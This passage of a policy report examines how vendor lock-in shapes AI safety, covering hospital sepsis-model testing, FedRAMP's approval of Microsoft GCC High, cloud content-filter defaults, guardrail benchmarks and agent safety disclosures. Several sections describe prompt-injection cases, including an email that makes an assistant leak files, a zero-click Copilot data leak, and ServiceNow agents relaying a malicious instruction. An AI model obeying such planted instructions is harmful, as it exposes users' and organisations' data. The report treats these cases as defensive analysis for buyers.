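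Membership in a hospital system can explain some of the 28-point gap in accuracy testing, but probably not all of it. ONC's sample had 1,197 hospitals using Epic, the leading vendor, and 883 using others. Of these 2,080 hospitals, 460 were independent. Even if all 460 used other vendors and only system membership affected testing, Epic's customers would test at the system rate of 76% and the rest at about 58%, a gap of 18 points. The remaining 10 points must come from something else, which could be the vendor, money or staff. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher profit margins tested more. Size matters less, with 65% of small hospitals testing accuracy against 74% of large ones.

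Data on AI use give some idea of how much the gap in testing might shrink after adjusting for differences between hospitals. In ONC's figures, 90% of the leading vendor's customers used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals, a gap of 40 points. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* adjusted for size, ownership, location and system membership, and estimated the vendor's effect on the use of machine learning at 20.6 points, about half as much. If the gap in testing shrank in the same proportion, about 14 points would remain.

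For-profit hospitals may also distort the comparison. They rarely used their record vendor's predictive AI and reported extensive testing. Only 6.5% already had generative AI in 2024, while 51.4% planned to start using it within a year. They therefore account for part of the raw pattern in which hospitals without the vendor's AI, and hospitals that test thoroughly, were planning to use generative AI rather than already using it. Everson and colleagues adjusted for ownership, so their adjusted results avoid this problem. But large chains own many for-profit hospitals, and if a chain makes one decision for all its hospitals, the 222 in ONC's sample may represent only a few independent choices.

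### What does "tested" mean?

Hospitals reported all the survey figures on testing themselves, usually through the chief information officer, who may not want to admit that nobody checked. In 2024, 82% said they had tested at least a few models for accuracy and 15% did not know, leaving about 3% that said they had tested none. Some of the "don't know" answers probably mean no. About half of the hospitals did not respond. The researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that respond less, but they could not correct for careful hospitals being more willing to respond.

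An honest "yes" can also refer to very different tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports two evaluations of Epic's second sepsis model on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The usual method, which takes each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, gave an AUC of 0.86. Counting every score separately gave 0.62.

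The two differ so much because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, or 480 scores in a five-day stay. The usual method counts one high score at any time before sepsis as a success, even if it came days earlier and the nurse saw low scores in between. Of the patients the model flagged, 14.5% had sepsis, but only 4% of the individual high scores were correct. A hospital could run either test and report that it had checked the model's accuracy.

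Testing also protects patients only once the hospital acts on the result. Michigan's researchers published their poor results for the first sepsis model in June 2021. Michigan was still using that model to trigger alerts when it moved to the second version in November 2024, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues. It may have had good reasons, since a weak alert can be better than none and building a replacement is expensive. But if a hospital with its own data scientists and a published study took more than three years to change models, the share of hospitals that test their models could differ greatly from the share whose models are safe.

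### Selection, effort or default?

The surveys are weak evidence on the selection effect, because they record who supplied a hospital's AI but not what else the hospital considered. The best evidence of a better alternative comes from *Early Warning Scores with and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), which compared six scores that warn when a patient is getting worse, using 362,926 patient encounters at seven hospitals. NEWS, a free score that uses no AI, was significantly more accurate than Epic's Deterioration Index. A machine-learning score called eCART was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.895.

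A hospital relying on Epic's index could therefore have had a better warning score without paying for a licence. This meets one of the two conditions for the selection effect, in one product category. It is unknown how many hospitals chose the index because it was already in their record system, and how many compared it with NEWS and preferred it for another reason.

We can learn little about the effort effect from the hospital data, because nobody has measured what Epic spends on safety or how that spending changes when customers can leave more easily. Outsiders published evidence of a weakness in the sepsis model, and about a year later Epic released a much better version, although its customers were no freer to leave than before. This sequence fits Burnat and Davidson's model, in which independent audit can make a vendor work harder even when its customers are locked in. But Epic may already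 have been working on the new version, and a vendor afraid of losing customers might have found the weakness without outside help.

The data fit the default effect best. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the better sepsis model, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still on the original. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied two county emergency departments that were still using the original in 2023. Hospitals on the original could get a better control without changing vendors, by replacing it with Epic's newer model.

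For some hospitals, this was harder than changing a setting. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends retraining the new model on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters. A small hospital with 5,000 encounters a year would need seven years of records and someone who knows how to use them.

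## What happened when the US government reviewed a cloud service it already depended on?

An organisation that rents its email can't check how well the vendor protects its data the way a hospital can test a vendor's AI model against what later happens to patients. US federal agencies therefore rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a GSA office that reviews the security of cloud services. For one Microsoft service, FedRAMP's reviewers spent nearly five years asking for evidence they never fully got. They then approved the service, largely because agencies were already using it.

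### How FedRAMP works

The Obama administration created FedRAMP in 2011, while it was pushing agencies to move their computing into vendors' data centres. Until then, each agency had vetted cloud services for itself. FedRAMP was meant to let them all rely on one good review. Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022, as FedRAMP's *Timeline* records.

FedRAMP could not keep up with applications, so many agencies took what became known as the agency path. The vendor first pays an outside firm to assess the service. An agency that wants the service then does its own review against FedRAMP's standards and, if satisfied, signs an authorisation to operate. The agency can then start using the service before FedRAMP's office has looked at it. Meanwhile, FedRAMP lists the service as "in process" on its public Marketplace, where other agencies shop for products.

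An assessment firm that writes harsh reports risks losing clients. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP encouraged these firms to tell its reviewers privately about problems they would not put in a report. GSA told ProPublica that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations, and that firms should report problems formally.

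### Nearly five years of questions

The service was Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. ProPublica based its account on internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous.

The Justice Department authorised GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. GCC High's application reached FedRAMP that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where Microsoft encrypts and decrypts it, because anyone who intercepts unencrypted data can read it. Microsoft said this was too difficult to do for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where encryption began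 and ended.

Reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Microsoft blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams and said it had found other ways to share the information. People familiar with Microsoft's technology gave ProPublica another explanation: the company had built its cloud on decades-old code that its own engineers struggled to map.

A former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, the outside assessors Microsoft had hired, both privately told FedRAMP they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet and stands by its recommendation of GCC High. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

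In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. By then, his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with the company. Two months later, Microsoft and the Justice Department met with FedRAMP to object. Microsoft's representative argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the assessor and the department, and the department's chief information officer supported him.

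A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team was able to review only two of GCC High's many services, email and Teams. It found "fundamental" problems, including with how Microsoft scanned for security flaws and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture."

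FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024, with conditions for continued oversight. In a cover report, it listed deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and advised agencies to study the documents and question Microsoft directly.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it never received the team's findings, that it has met the conditions, and that its authorised products meet federal security requirements. GSA did not answer written questions about GCC High, but said in general terms that FedRAMP has since strengthened its oversight and that its job is to assess whether vendors have given agencies enough information.

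### How much did existing use matter?

The best evidence is the reason the team gave for approval in its own summary: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." By late 2024, the service had spread from the Justice Department to other agencies and to defence contractors. Some contractors feared that without the authorisation they would be breaking Pentagon rules, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

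A staff shortage also contributed to the approval. ProPublica reports in a companion article on lessons for buying AI that FedRAMP approved GCC High partly because it lacked the resources to continue. The 480 hours amount to about twelve weeks of one person's full-time work, spread over three years. FedRAMP (2025) later described itself as "operating in crisis" in the autumn of 2024, with authorisations taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. But refusing an incomplete application takes no more staff time than approving it. FedRAMP had already refused GCC High's application in 2023, and the staff shortage doesn't explain why it reversed that decision.

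Approval may even have been the right choice by then. Let h be the extra harm an agency can expect from a poorly understood service, compared with the best alternative, and let c be what it would cost the agency to do without the service. Refusing is worthwhile when

h > c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that h is $4 million. Before anyone has deployed the service, c might be $1 million, the extra price of a second-choice product, so FedRAMP should refuse. Once agencies have moved all their email and files to it, c might be $10 million, so approval with conditions becomes cheaper even though the service is no safer. In practice, FedRAMP's reviewers had no way to estimate h, and one told the Justice Department that they could not "even quantify the unknowns".

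On this view, the mistake came in 2020, when the rules let departments deploy the service before the central review was complete. Those rules had a purpose, since a department that waited for FedRAMP might have spent years on old servers, which Justice officials considered worse than the cloud.

Deploying a service during its review also weakens the vendor's reason to cooperate, because each month of delay makes the service harder for the government to reject. ProPublica's account does not show that Microsoft delayed on purpose. The company had a reason to finish quickly, and its representative complained that the wait was holding back sales.

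Burnat and Davidson's model assumes a regulator who can penalise the vendor no matter how much customers depend on it. At FedRAMP, the customers' dependence also influenced the reviewer. The Justice Department had a particular stake in the result because its officials had approved the service and would have taken the blame for a serious breach. When the buyers and the reviewer belong to the same government, lock-in can weaken the review that was supposed to make up for it.

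Nobody has shown that GCC High was less secure than a rival's product. The missing diagrams may mean that encryption was missing, or only that it was undocumented. Amazon and Google provided better documents, which made their products easier to judge. That is valuable in itself, but the reviewers did not test the three companies' services against the same attacks.

### The logs that cost extra

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online. The official account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private-sector experts that investigated major cyberattacks.

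The hackers had a stolen Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. They read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to ProPublica, the government accounts were on GCC, a cheaper version of GCC High, and FedRAMP had already authorised GCC.

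The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the break-in. It was able to because it paid for a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access in that log. The rule raised several alerts on 16 June. It had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

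MailItemsAccessed came only with a premium product included in Microsoft's G5 licence, and few if any of the other victims had bought it. Microsoft turned on the extra logging for them after the intrusion but could not supply earlier logs because it had not collected them. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken data on 21 June. Later logs showed that the hackers had had access since 6 June, and Commerce could not fully check for itself what they had done.

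Detecting the intrusion took experienced staff as well as the log. The State Department's staff had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. A county without a security analyst would probably have missed the intrusion even with the G5 licence, although an outside investigator could have used the log afterwards.

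The intrusion became public in July 2023, and Microsoft faced criticism for charging extra for the logs. Within about a week, it announced it would add detailed email-access logs to its standard service for free, and federal agencies on cheaper licences received them in early 2024. The Board still recommended that every cloud provider include basic security logs by default and without charge.

Price had been the main obstacle, since Microsoft could switch on the logging for a victim whenever it chose to. Storing such a large log for every customer does cost money, so the charge was not simply arbitrary. As with Epic's sepsis model, the improvement followed public evidence of a failure, even though customers were still locked in. In this case, though, it took an espionage campaign against senior officials to show that the log should be standard.

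Giving a security feature away can also increase dependence. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft offered government customers a free trial of a security upgrade. ProPublica found that switching to a competitor after the trial would have been cumbersome and costly, so agencies had little choice but to pay for the more expensive subscription. Microsoft says its only goal was to answer an urgent government request. Agencies with the G5 licence, which included the better logs, later qualified for a free year of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

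The Board compared Microsoft with its rivals and concluded that other cloud providers had security controls Microsoft lacked. It also called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The comparison is better evidence for the selection effect than anything in the GCC High case, because it concerns actual controls. But it mainly covers how the companies protected their login systems in 2023, and a rival with stronger login protection could still be worse at handling permissions or spam. Microsoft says it has since made redesigning its systems for security a company-wide priority.

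### An AI assistant on the same service

An assistant that summarises an agency's email relies on the same logins, permissions and encryption as the email itself, so it inherits any weakness in them. It also adds new data flows between the mailbox and the AI model. If a vendor cannot show where it encrypts ordinary email, reviewers should expect at least as much trouble with the assistant.

The lesson about logs applies directly to the assistant. Suppose an email with hidden instructions causes it to open 40 files and send their contents to an outsider. If only the more expensive licence includes a log of what it did, agencies with the cheaper one will be in the same position as the Commerce Department in 2023.

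Neither case concerns the model's own behaviour. Encryption does not stop an assistant from obeying a malicious email, because the assistant reads the decrypted text with the user's permission. An agency could have perfect data-flow diagrams and still use an assistant that leaks whatever an attacker asks for.

A new assistant gives an agency an advantage that the Justice Department lost with GCC High. Few staff depend on the assistant at first, so the agency can refuse or limit it with little disruption. A review before rollout can therefore be much stricter than one two years later, even if the agency cannot replace the underlying email service.

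### FedRAMP since then

FedRAMP now approves services much faster. By autumn 2024 it had approved just over 350 in 13 years, about 27 a year. In the following fiscal year it completed 144. GSA (2025) said an authorisation took about five weeks. FedRAMP did this with less money and fewer people, about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. Former staff told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp, which GSA disputes.

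Much of the change comes from FedRAMP 20x, a new process that opened to all vendors in the summer of 2026 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). Vendors can apply without an agency having authorised the service first. They submit a record of their security decisions and evidence on a set of "key security indicators", such as whether they review their logs, instead of a long written security plan. Four classes replace the old low, moderate and high levels. The table combines FedRAMP's rules (2026) with a count of certificates from *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026).

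| Class | Old equivalent | Outside assessment | Automated checks per indicator | 20x certificates, early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (entry level) | Optional, if the service recently passed another accepted scheme | Optional | 7 |
| B | Low | Required | 1 recommended | 12, all from the pilot |
| C | Moderate | Required | At least 2 | 1, and about 14 from the pilot |
| D | High | Required | At least 4 | None |

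AI assistants got a faster route in August 2025. FedRAMP (2025) gave priority to chatbots for everyday use by federal workers if they met five criteria. The service needed business features such as single sign-on, had to keep each customer's data separate, and had to be available through GSA's purchasing schedule. It also needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. The vendor had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

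ChatGPT was the first to qualify and now has a pilot certificate in Class C. Google's Gemini has one in Class B. Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full Class C certificate in autumn 2026, and Anthropic has begun the process.

Neither the five criteria nor the 46 indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) concern how a model behaves. A certified service can also change its models. In August 2026, agencies got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorised. Kelley notes in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) that this came weeks after one of the new models was involved in an autonomous cyberattack. An official who reads "FedRAMP certified" on a purchase form could easily miss that the certificate covers the service's security, not what its models might do.

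### Would the new process have stopped GCC High?

FedRAMP's reviewers noticed soon after the application arrived in 2020 that it lacked encryption details. Refusing a service that agencies already used was harder than spotting the missing details.

Faster reviews should help with that, because a service has far less time to spread in five weeks than in five years. Direct applications also reduce that time, because the central review no longer has to wait for an agency to adopt the service.

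Other changes work in the opposite direction. The AI route favours products that several agencies already want. This is sensible for a small office choosing what to review first, but it means refusing a product will disappoint powerful customers. According to Will, FedRAMP reported that services with pilot certificates were already widely used across government, although it lacked the data to show how widely. In July 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that a vendor can win a contract without already being certified (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

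FedRAMP has also narrowed its own role. A 2024 White House memo called for it to test vendors' security claims as an expert body. GSA now says that FedRAMP does not determine whether a service is secure enough, and only makes sure agencies have the information to decide. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says it replaced the term "authorization" with "certification" partly because too many people thought its approval accepted the risk for the whole government. This more honestly reflects what a small office can do, but it leaves the decision with agencies that often lack the staff to make it and may already depend on the product.

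The new rules on encryption are mixed. In the 2025 pilot, FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Standard* required vendors to "clearly identify, document, and explain information flows", which Microsoft had not done to the reviewers' satisfaction. Under the current indicator, vendors need only keep information "encrypted or otherwise secured from unwanted access or modification". FedRAMP also no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive enough to need government-validated encryption. Vendors document where they use it, and agencies judge whether that is sufficient.

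Automated checks would catch a server where someone had turned off encryption, and they would run daily instead of yearly. They would help much less with a route between servers that nobody had mapped. Vendors still have to supply the assessor's report, though FedRAMP's guidance now instructs assessors to challenge vendors' claims and report disagreements plainly. FedRAMP (2026) acknowledged that assessors in the moderate-level pilot were unsure how deeply to test.

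The most useful reforms may be those that give FedRAMP options between approval and refusal. Since July 2026, its Marketplace has been able to publicly list a certified service as "in remediation" or under a corrective action plan, according to FedRAMP's changelog (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), vendors must also file quarterly reports that list the weaknesses they have accepted, any incidents, and the agencies using the service directly. A public warning could lose the vendor new customers without burdening agencies, so it remains a credible threat even after refusal no longer is.

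GCC High holds data at the old "high" level, where FedRAMP has yet to certify any service under its new process, 20x. FedRAMP published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot only in October 2026. It will stop accepting new applications under the older process in June 2027, and existing certificates will last until at least the end of 2028. When Microsoft moves GCC High to 20x, FedRAMP will again have to review a service that agencies cannot easily give up.

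## Are the AI safeguards that incumbents supply weaker than the alternatives?

FedRAMP certification does not cover how an AI model behaves, so an agency that wants to compare vendors on model behavior has to examine their safeguards directly. Microsoft, Amazon and Google publish the default settings of their cloud platforms for building AI applications, and researchers have tested some cloud filters against those of specialist companies. Much less is public about the AI assistants built into office software.

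### What the clouds switch on by default

All three companies offer content filters along with access to AI models. Microsoft's filter checks text for four kinds of harm (hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm) and rates the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. By default, it blocks anything rated medium or high. It also checks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules.

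Google has similar filters but ships them switched off. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, "off" has been the default since Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only the filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data stay on whatever the customer does. The default is also "off" on Google's separate service for software developers, according to Google's *Safety settings*. (One set of instructions for programmers in Google's cloud documentation still gives "medium" as the default, so an administrator reading in a hurry could believe the filters are on.)

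Amazon's *Create your guardrail* describes how AWS customers build a "guardrail" by choosing from filters for harmful content, prompt attacks, personal data and other problems. A customer that never creates a guardrail gets none of these filters.

| Platform | Harmful-content filters | Detection of prompt attacks | Log of prompts and answers | Who can change the settings | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
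| Microsoft Foundry | On, blocking medium and high | On for attacks typed by the user | Not covered | The customer | 5 June 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Off | Not covered | Not covered | The customer, except for two fixed filters | 25 July 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | None until the customer creates a guardrail | None until the customer creates a guardrail | Off | The customer, whose central administrators can impose a guardrail on every account | 31 July 2026 (filters), 2 September 2026 (logging) |

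"Not covered" means that the vendor's page on its filters leaves the subject out.

A customer who changes nothing therefore gets the most filtering from Microsoft. This doesn't necessarily make Microsoft's customers the safest, because the models also have their own safety training. Strict defaults can also block content that customers need. A hospital's assistant has to discuss self-harm, and a police department's has to summarise violent crimes. When Rehman (2025) complained on Microsoft's help forum that a bot could not process valid customer information, a Microsoft moderator blamed the default filters and acknowledged that they sometimes block legitimate inputs.

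Microsoft's defaults also omit a check that the county with 5,000 office staff would want. They check for attacks that a user types, but an administrator has to switch on the check for instructions hidden in a document or an email. But one user who answered Mujtaba (2026) on the same forum recommended switching off both checks because they raise too many false alarms, and said that customers must apply to Microsoft for further exemptions.

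Amazon Bedrock's log of prompts and answers stays off until the customer sets up storage for it, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Once on, the log still misses requests sent through one of Bedrock's newer addresses. In 2023, the Commerce Department needed a log that nobody had kept. But a complete record of prompts contains sensitive data, and anyone who can read the log can see text that the filters blocked, unencrypted, so some customers may have good reason to leave it off.

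Large organisations have a further problem, because each department may run its own Amazon account with its own settings. Since April 2026, a central security team has been able to impose one guardrail on all of these accounts (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). AWS has also published a design for a system that emails an administrator when someone uses a model without a guardrail, but it works only if the customer has switched on logging.

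All these settings belong to platforms for building applications, not to finished products such as an email assistant.

### Does the same model come with the same safeguards?

Anthropic's Claude models come with its safety training whether a company buys them directly or through one of the three clouds. Its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, also come with extra rules wherever they are sold. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists two main ones: classifiers check all traffic in real time, and by default the system keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days so that automated tools can find misuse spread over many requests.

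The service through which a customer accesses a model affects who monitors the traffic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that for Fable 5 and 5.1, Amazon stores the data, its own staff may review whatever a classifier has flagged, and nothing goes to Anthropic. Amazon also resells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the stored data itself, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, Amazon keeps only the flagged traffic. A developer with access to traffic from every cloud could connect incidents that each provider sees only in part, but customers may prefer that fewer companies read their data.

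The platform can add its own safeguards to the developer's. Microsoft applies default filters to all models in Foundry except audio models, while Bedrock customers have to create a guardrail to get anything similar. A customer who buys through an incumbent therefore gets roughly the developer's safeguards, plus any that the incumbent switches on.

Business customers have already changed one of these safeguards. When Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use it only if they let Amazon send their prompts to Anthropic for 30-day retention and possible human review. For every earlier model, the data had stayed with Amazon. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that hospitals had legal agreements with Amazon that might not cover Anthropic, and that a German practitioner called the rule a deal breaker. Amazon has since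 taken over the review, and AWS's *Data retention* now describes the old arrangement as "legacy".

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a replacement designed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers will be able to keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, and any alarms will go to their own staff. Until the replacement is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from enterprises and notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention.

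Anthropic argues that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, which implies that customers whose requests are not retained have less protection against it for now. The New York garages similarly gave leniency to customers who could go elsewhere. The final design may lose little of this protection, because automated systems will still look for patterns over time, and a bank's security team may recognise stolen credentials sooner than Anthropic would. It protects less well against misuse by the customer itself, because the customer receives the alerts.

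### Filters tested side by side

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on real chatbot failures. It collected 68 published conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved, and rewrote the chatbot's answers to make 68 harmless versions. It then ran both sets through ten moderation systems and, for comparison, three general-purpose models instructed to act as moderators. The table gives seven of the results.

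| System | Type | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | Cloud platform | 48.5% | 1.5% |
| Lakera | Specialist | 55.9% | 48.5% |
| LLM Guard | Open source | 76.5% | 51.5% |
| Granite Guardian | Open model | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | Open model | 42.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o as moderator | General model | 89.7% | 7.4% |
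| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as moderator | General model | 88.2% | 4.4% |

The last column divides each system's false alarms by the 68 harmless conversations. (The figures that Le Jeune and colleagues call false positive rates are really the share of alarms that were false, which is a different quantity.)

Microsoft's filter caught about as many failures as most of the dedicated alternatives and raised far fewer false alarms. The test covered only 68 conversations, so the filter's true detection rate on failures like these could plausibly be as low as 37% or as high as 60%. LLM Guard clearly caught more, but it also flagged half of the harmless conversations, and few offices would tolerate that. Over a third of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed involved false information, which none of the dedicated filters could detect without access to the facts.

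The general models did best, although they had the advantage of a prompt listing the test's own hazard categories, and they cost more to run. Microsoft itself sold access to GPT-4o, so one of its customers could have had the best moderator in the test without changing vendors. (Le Jeune and colleagues work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems and may gain from showing that filters are not enough.)

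For attacks on the model, *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* gives a similar picture of Microsoft's filter. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reports that it caught 58.5% of attack prompts, and that 88% of its alarms were correct. Llama Guard 2, an open model from Meta, caught 49.7%, with 45.3% of its alarms correct. An open tool called LangKit caught more, at 65.4%, with 60.3% correct. The share of harmless prompts that each filter flagged follows from

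f = π·r·(1 − p) / [p·(1 − π)]

where r is the detection rate, p is the share of alarms that were correct, and π is the share of prompts that were attacks. The published accuracy figures imply that π was about 3.5%. Microsoft's filter then flagged about 0.3% of harmless prompts, LangKit 1.6% and Llama Guard 2 2.2%. Some small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves did better than more expensive open and commercial systems, but a research classifier is not something a county can buy.

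Specialist filters look stronger in a newer test, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compared 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the developers employs the three researchers. On 1,400 prompts, 300 of them harmless, the open filter Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. On two public sets of prompt injections, PIGuard, another dedicated detector, caught 92.1% with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Lakera's product caught 95.6% with a false-alarm rate of 14.4%, and no general model caught more than 69.2%.

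The difference in false alarms matters more than the difference in detection. If 100 of every 100,000 documents that reach the county's assistant contain malicious instructions, then at these rates PIGuard would catch 92 of them and wrongly flag about 300 harmless documents. Lakera's detector would catch about 96 and wrongly flag about 14,400.

Dedicated detectors did much worse on jailbreaks. In *BELLS-O*, every one flagged over a quarter of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, and Lakera's flagged 81.9%. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of the jailbreaks and flagged 12.5% of the harmless lookalikes. A buyer that replaced its cloud vendor's filter with a specialist's could therefore end up better or worse off, depending on which attacks it faces.

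None of the leaders in *BELLS-O* is a cloud platform's built-in filter. They show what a buyer can get elsewhere, but their scores can't be compared with those of Microsoft's filter in the 2025 tests, because the prompts were different and both kinds of product have changed since. Amazon's statement that its guardrails block up to 88% of harmful content isn't comparable either, because the figure is Amazon's own and includes images.

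Price should rarely stop anyone from adding an open filter. Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents per 1,000 prompts in the test, so if each of the county's 5,000 staff sent 20 prompts on 220 working days, the filter would cost about $2,800 a year. An engineer to run it would cost far more. The county could also put such a filter in front of a model it rents from its present cloud vendor, without switching vendors. It usually can't add one to a finished office assistant, because the vendor controls the path between the user and the model.

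### What agent vendors disclose

AI agents carry out tasks as well as answering questions, so a vendor needs to test the whole agent, including its tools and permissions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the makers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. It had eight safety fields for each agent, covering subjects such as guardrails, internal test results and outside testing.

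The 12 chat agents in the index, such as ChatGPT Agent, lacked public information in 44% of these eight fields on average. The 13 enterprise agents, which automate work inside a company's systems, lacked it in 66%.

Ordinary security certificates were much more common than safety tests. Of the 30 agents, 25 had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, but only five disclosed internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the 30. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself. HubSpot, whose agents are typical of the enterprise group, has certificates and paid for a penetration test, but published neither the test's method nor its results.

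Incumbency may not explain this, because the enterprise group includes younger companies such as n8n and Glean as well as established suppliers such as SAP, IBM and ServiceNow. Across the whole index, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported most thoroughly, and two smaller companies, Moonshot AI and Manus, reported least. Large vendors can also spread the cost of a safety report over more customers.

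Staufer and colleagues did not test any of the agents. If an enterprise vendor shows its results to customers under a confidentiality agreement, its agent could be safe and still score badly. When they asked the companies to correct their entries, only four gave substantive comments.

The enterprise products also leave more for the customer to set. Seven of the 13 have guardrails that customers can configure but no documented sandbox to contain an agent that goes wrong. HubSpot requires human approval by default when a user sets up an action, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. An organisation that accepts these settings may wrongly believe that a person approves each step.

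### Three cases where a setting mattered

Staufer and colleagues list eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Google's Gemini Enterprise and ServiceNow's agents.

The security company AppOmni reported in November 2025 that ServiceNow's default settings put a customer's agents into one team and let them find each other. A malicious instruction that reached a harmless agent could therefore cause a more powerful one to act. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and clarified its documentation. Customers could protect themselves by separating the agents or requiring human approval, but only if an administrator had heard about the problem and knew which settings to change.

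In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install or configure anything, and it said no customers had been affected. A central repair like this protects even the smallest town, which is one of the better arguments for buying an assistant from a vendor that runs the whole system.

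Amazon's launch of Fable 5 shows how even attentive customers can miss a new setting. The option to send data to Anthropic went live with the model, and security teams got no advance notice. Administrators could block it across an organisation, but according to InfoQ, Amazon put the instructions in a subsection of its documentation and did not announce them. Security tools that monitored ordinary Bedrock activity would also have failed to detect the change. Amazon later published guidance on keeping Fable 5 separate from other work.

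The first two cases were warnings from researchers, and the third was a dispute over privacy, so none of them shows how often harm actually occurred. Products with many users also attract more researchers, so a small rival may have no reported flaws only because nobody has examined it.

### Do businesses buy from the highest-rated developers?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI developers in its *AI Safety Index*. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, the highest grade among eight companies. These two companies also have the largest shares of business spending on API access. In the AI Agent Index, Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields.

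When choosing models, then, buyers are not favoring the worst-rated developers, but we can infer little from this about their reasons. The software engineers behind much of that spending may have picked Claude because it writes good code.

Such ratings are a poor guide to choosing between incumbents and newcomers. The eight companies rated did not include Microsoft or Amazon, although many organisations get their AI from one or the other. The grades also largely concern how a developer plans for extreme risks, rather than whether an assistant follows the permissions on a salary folder.

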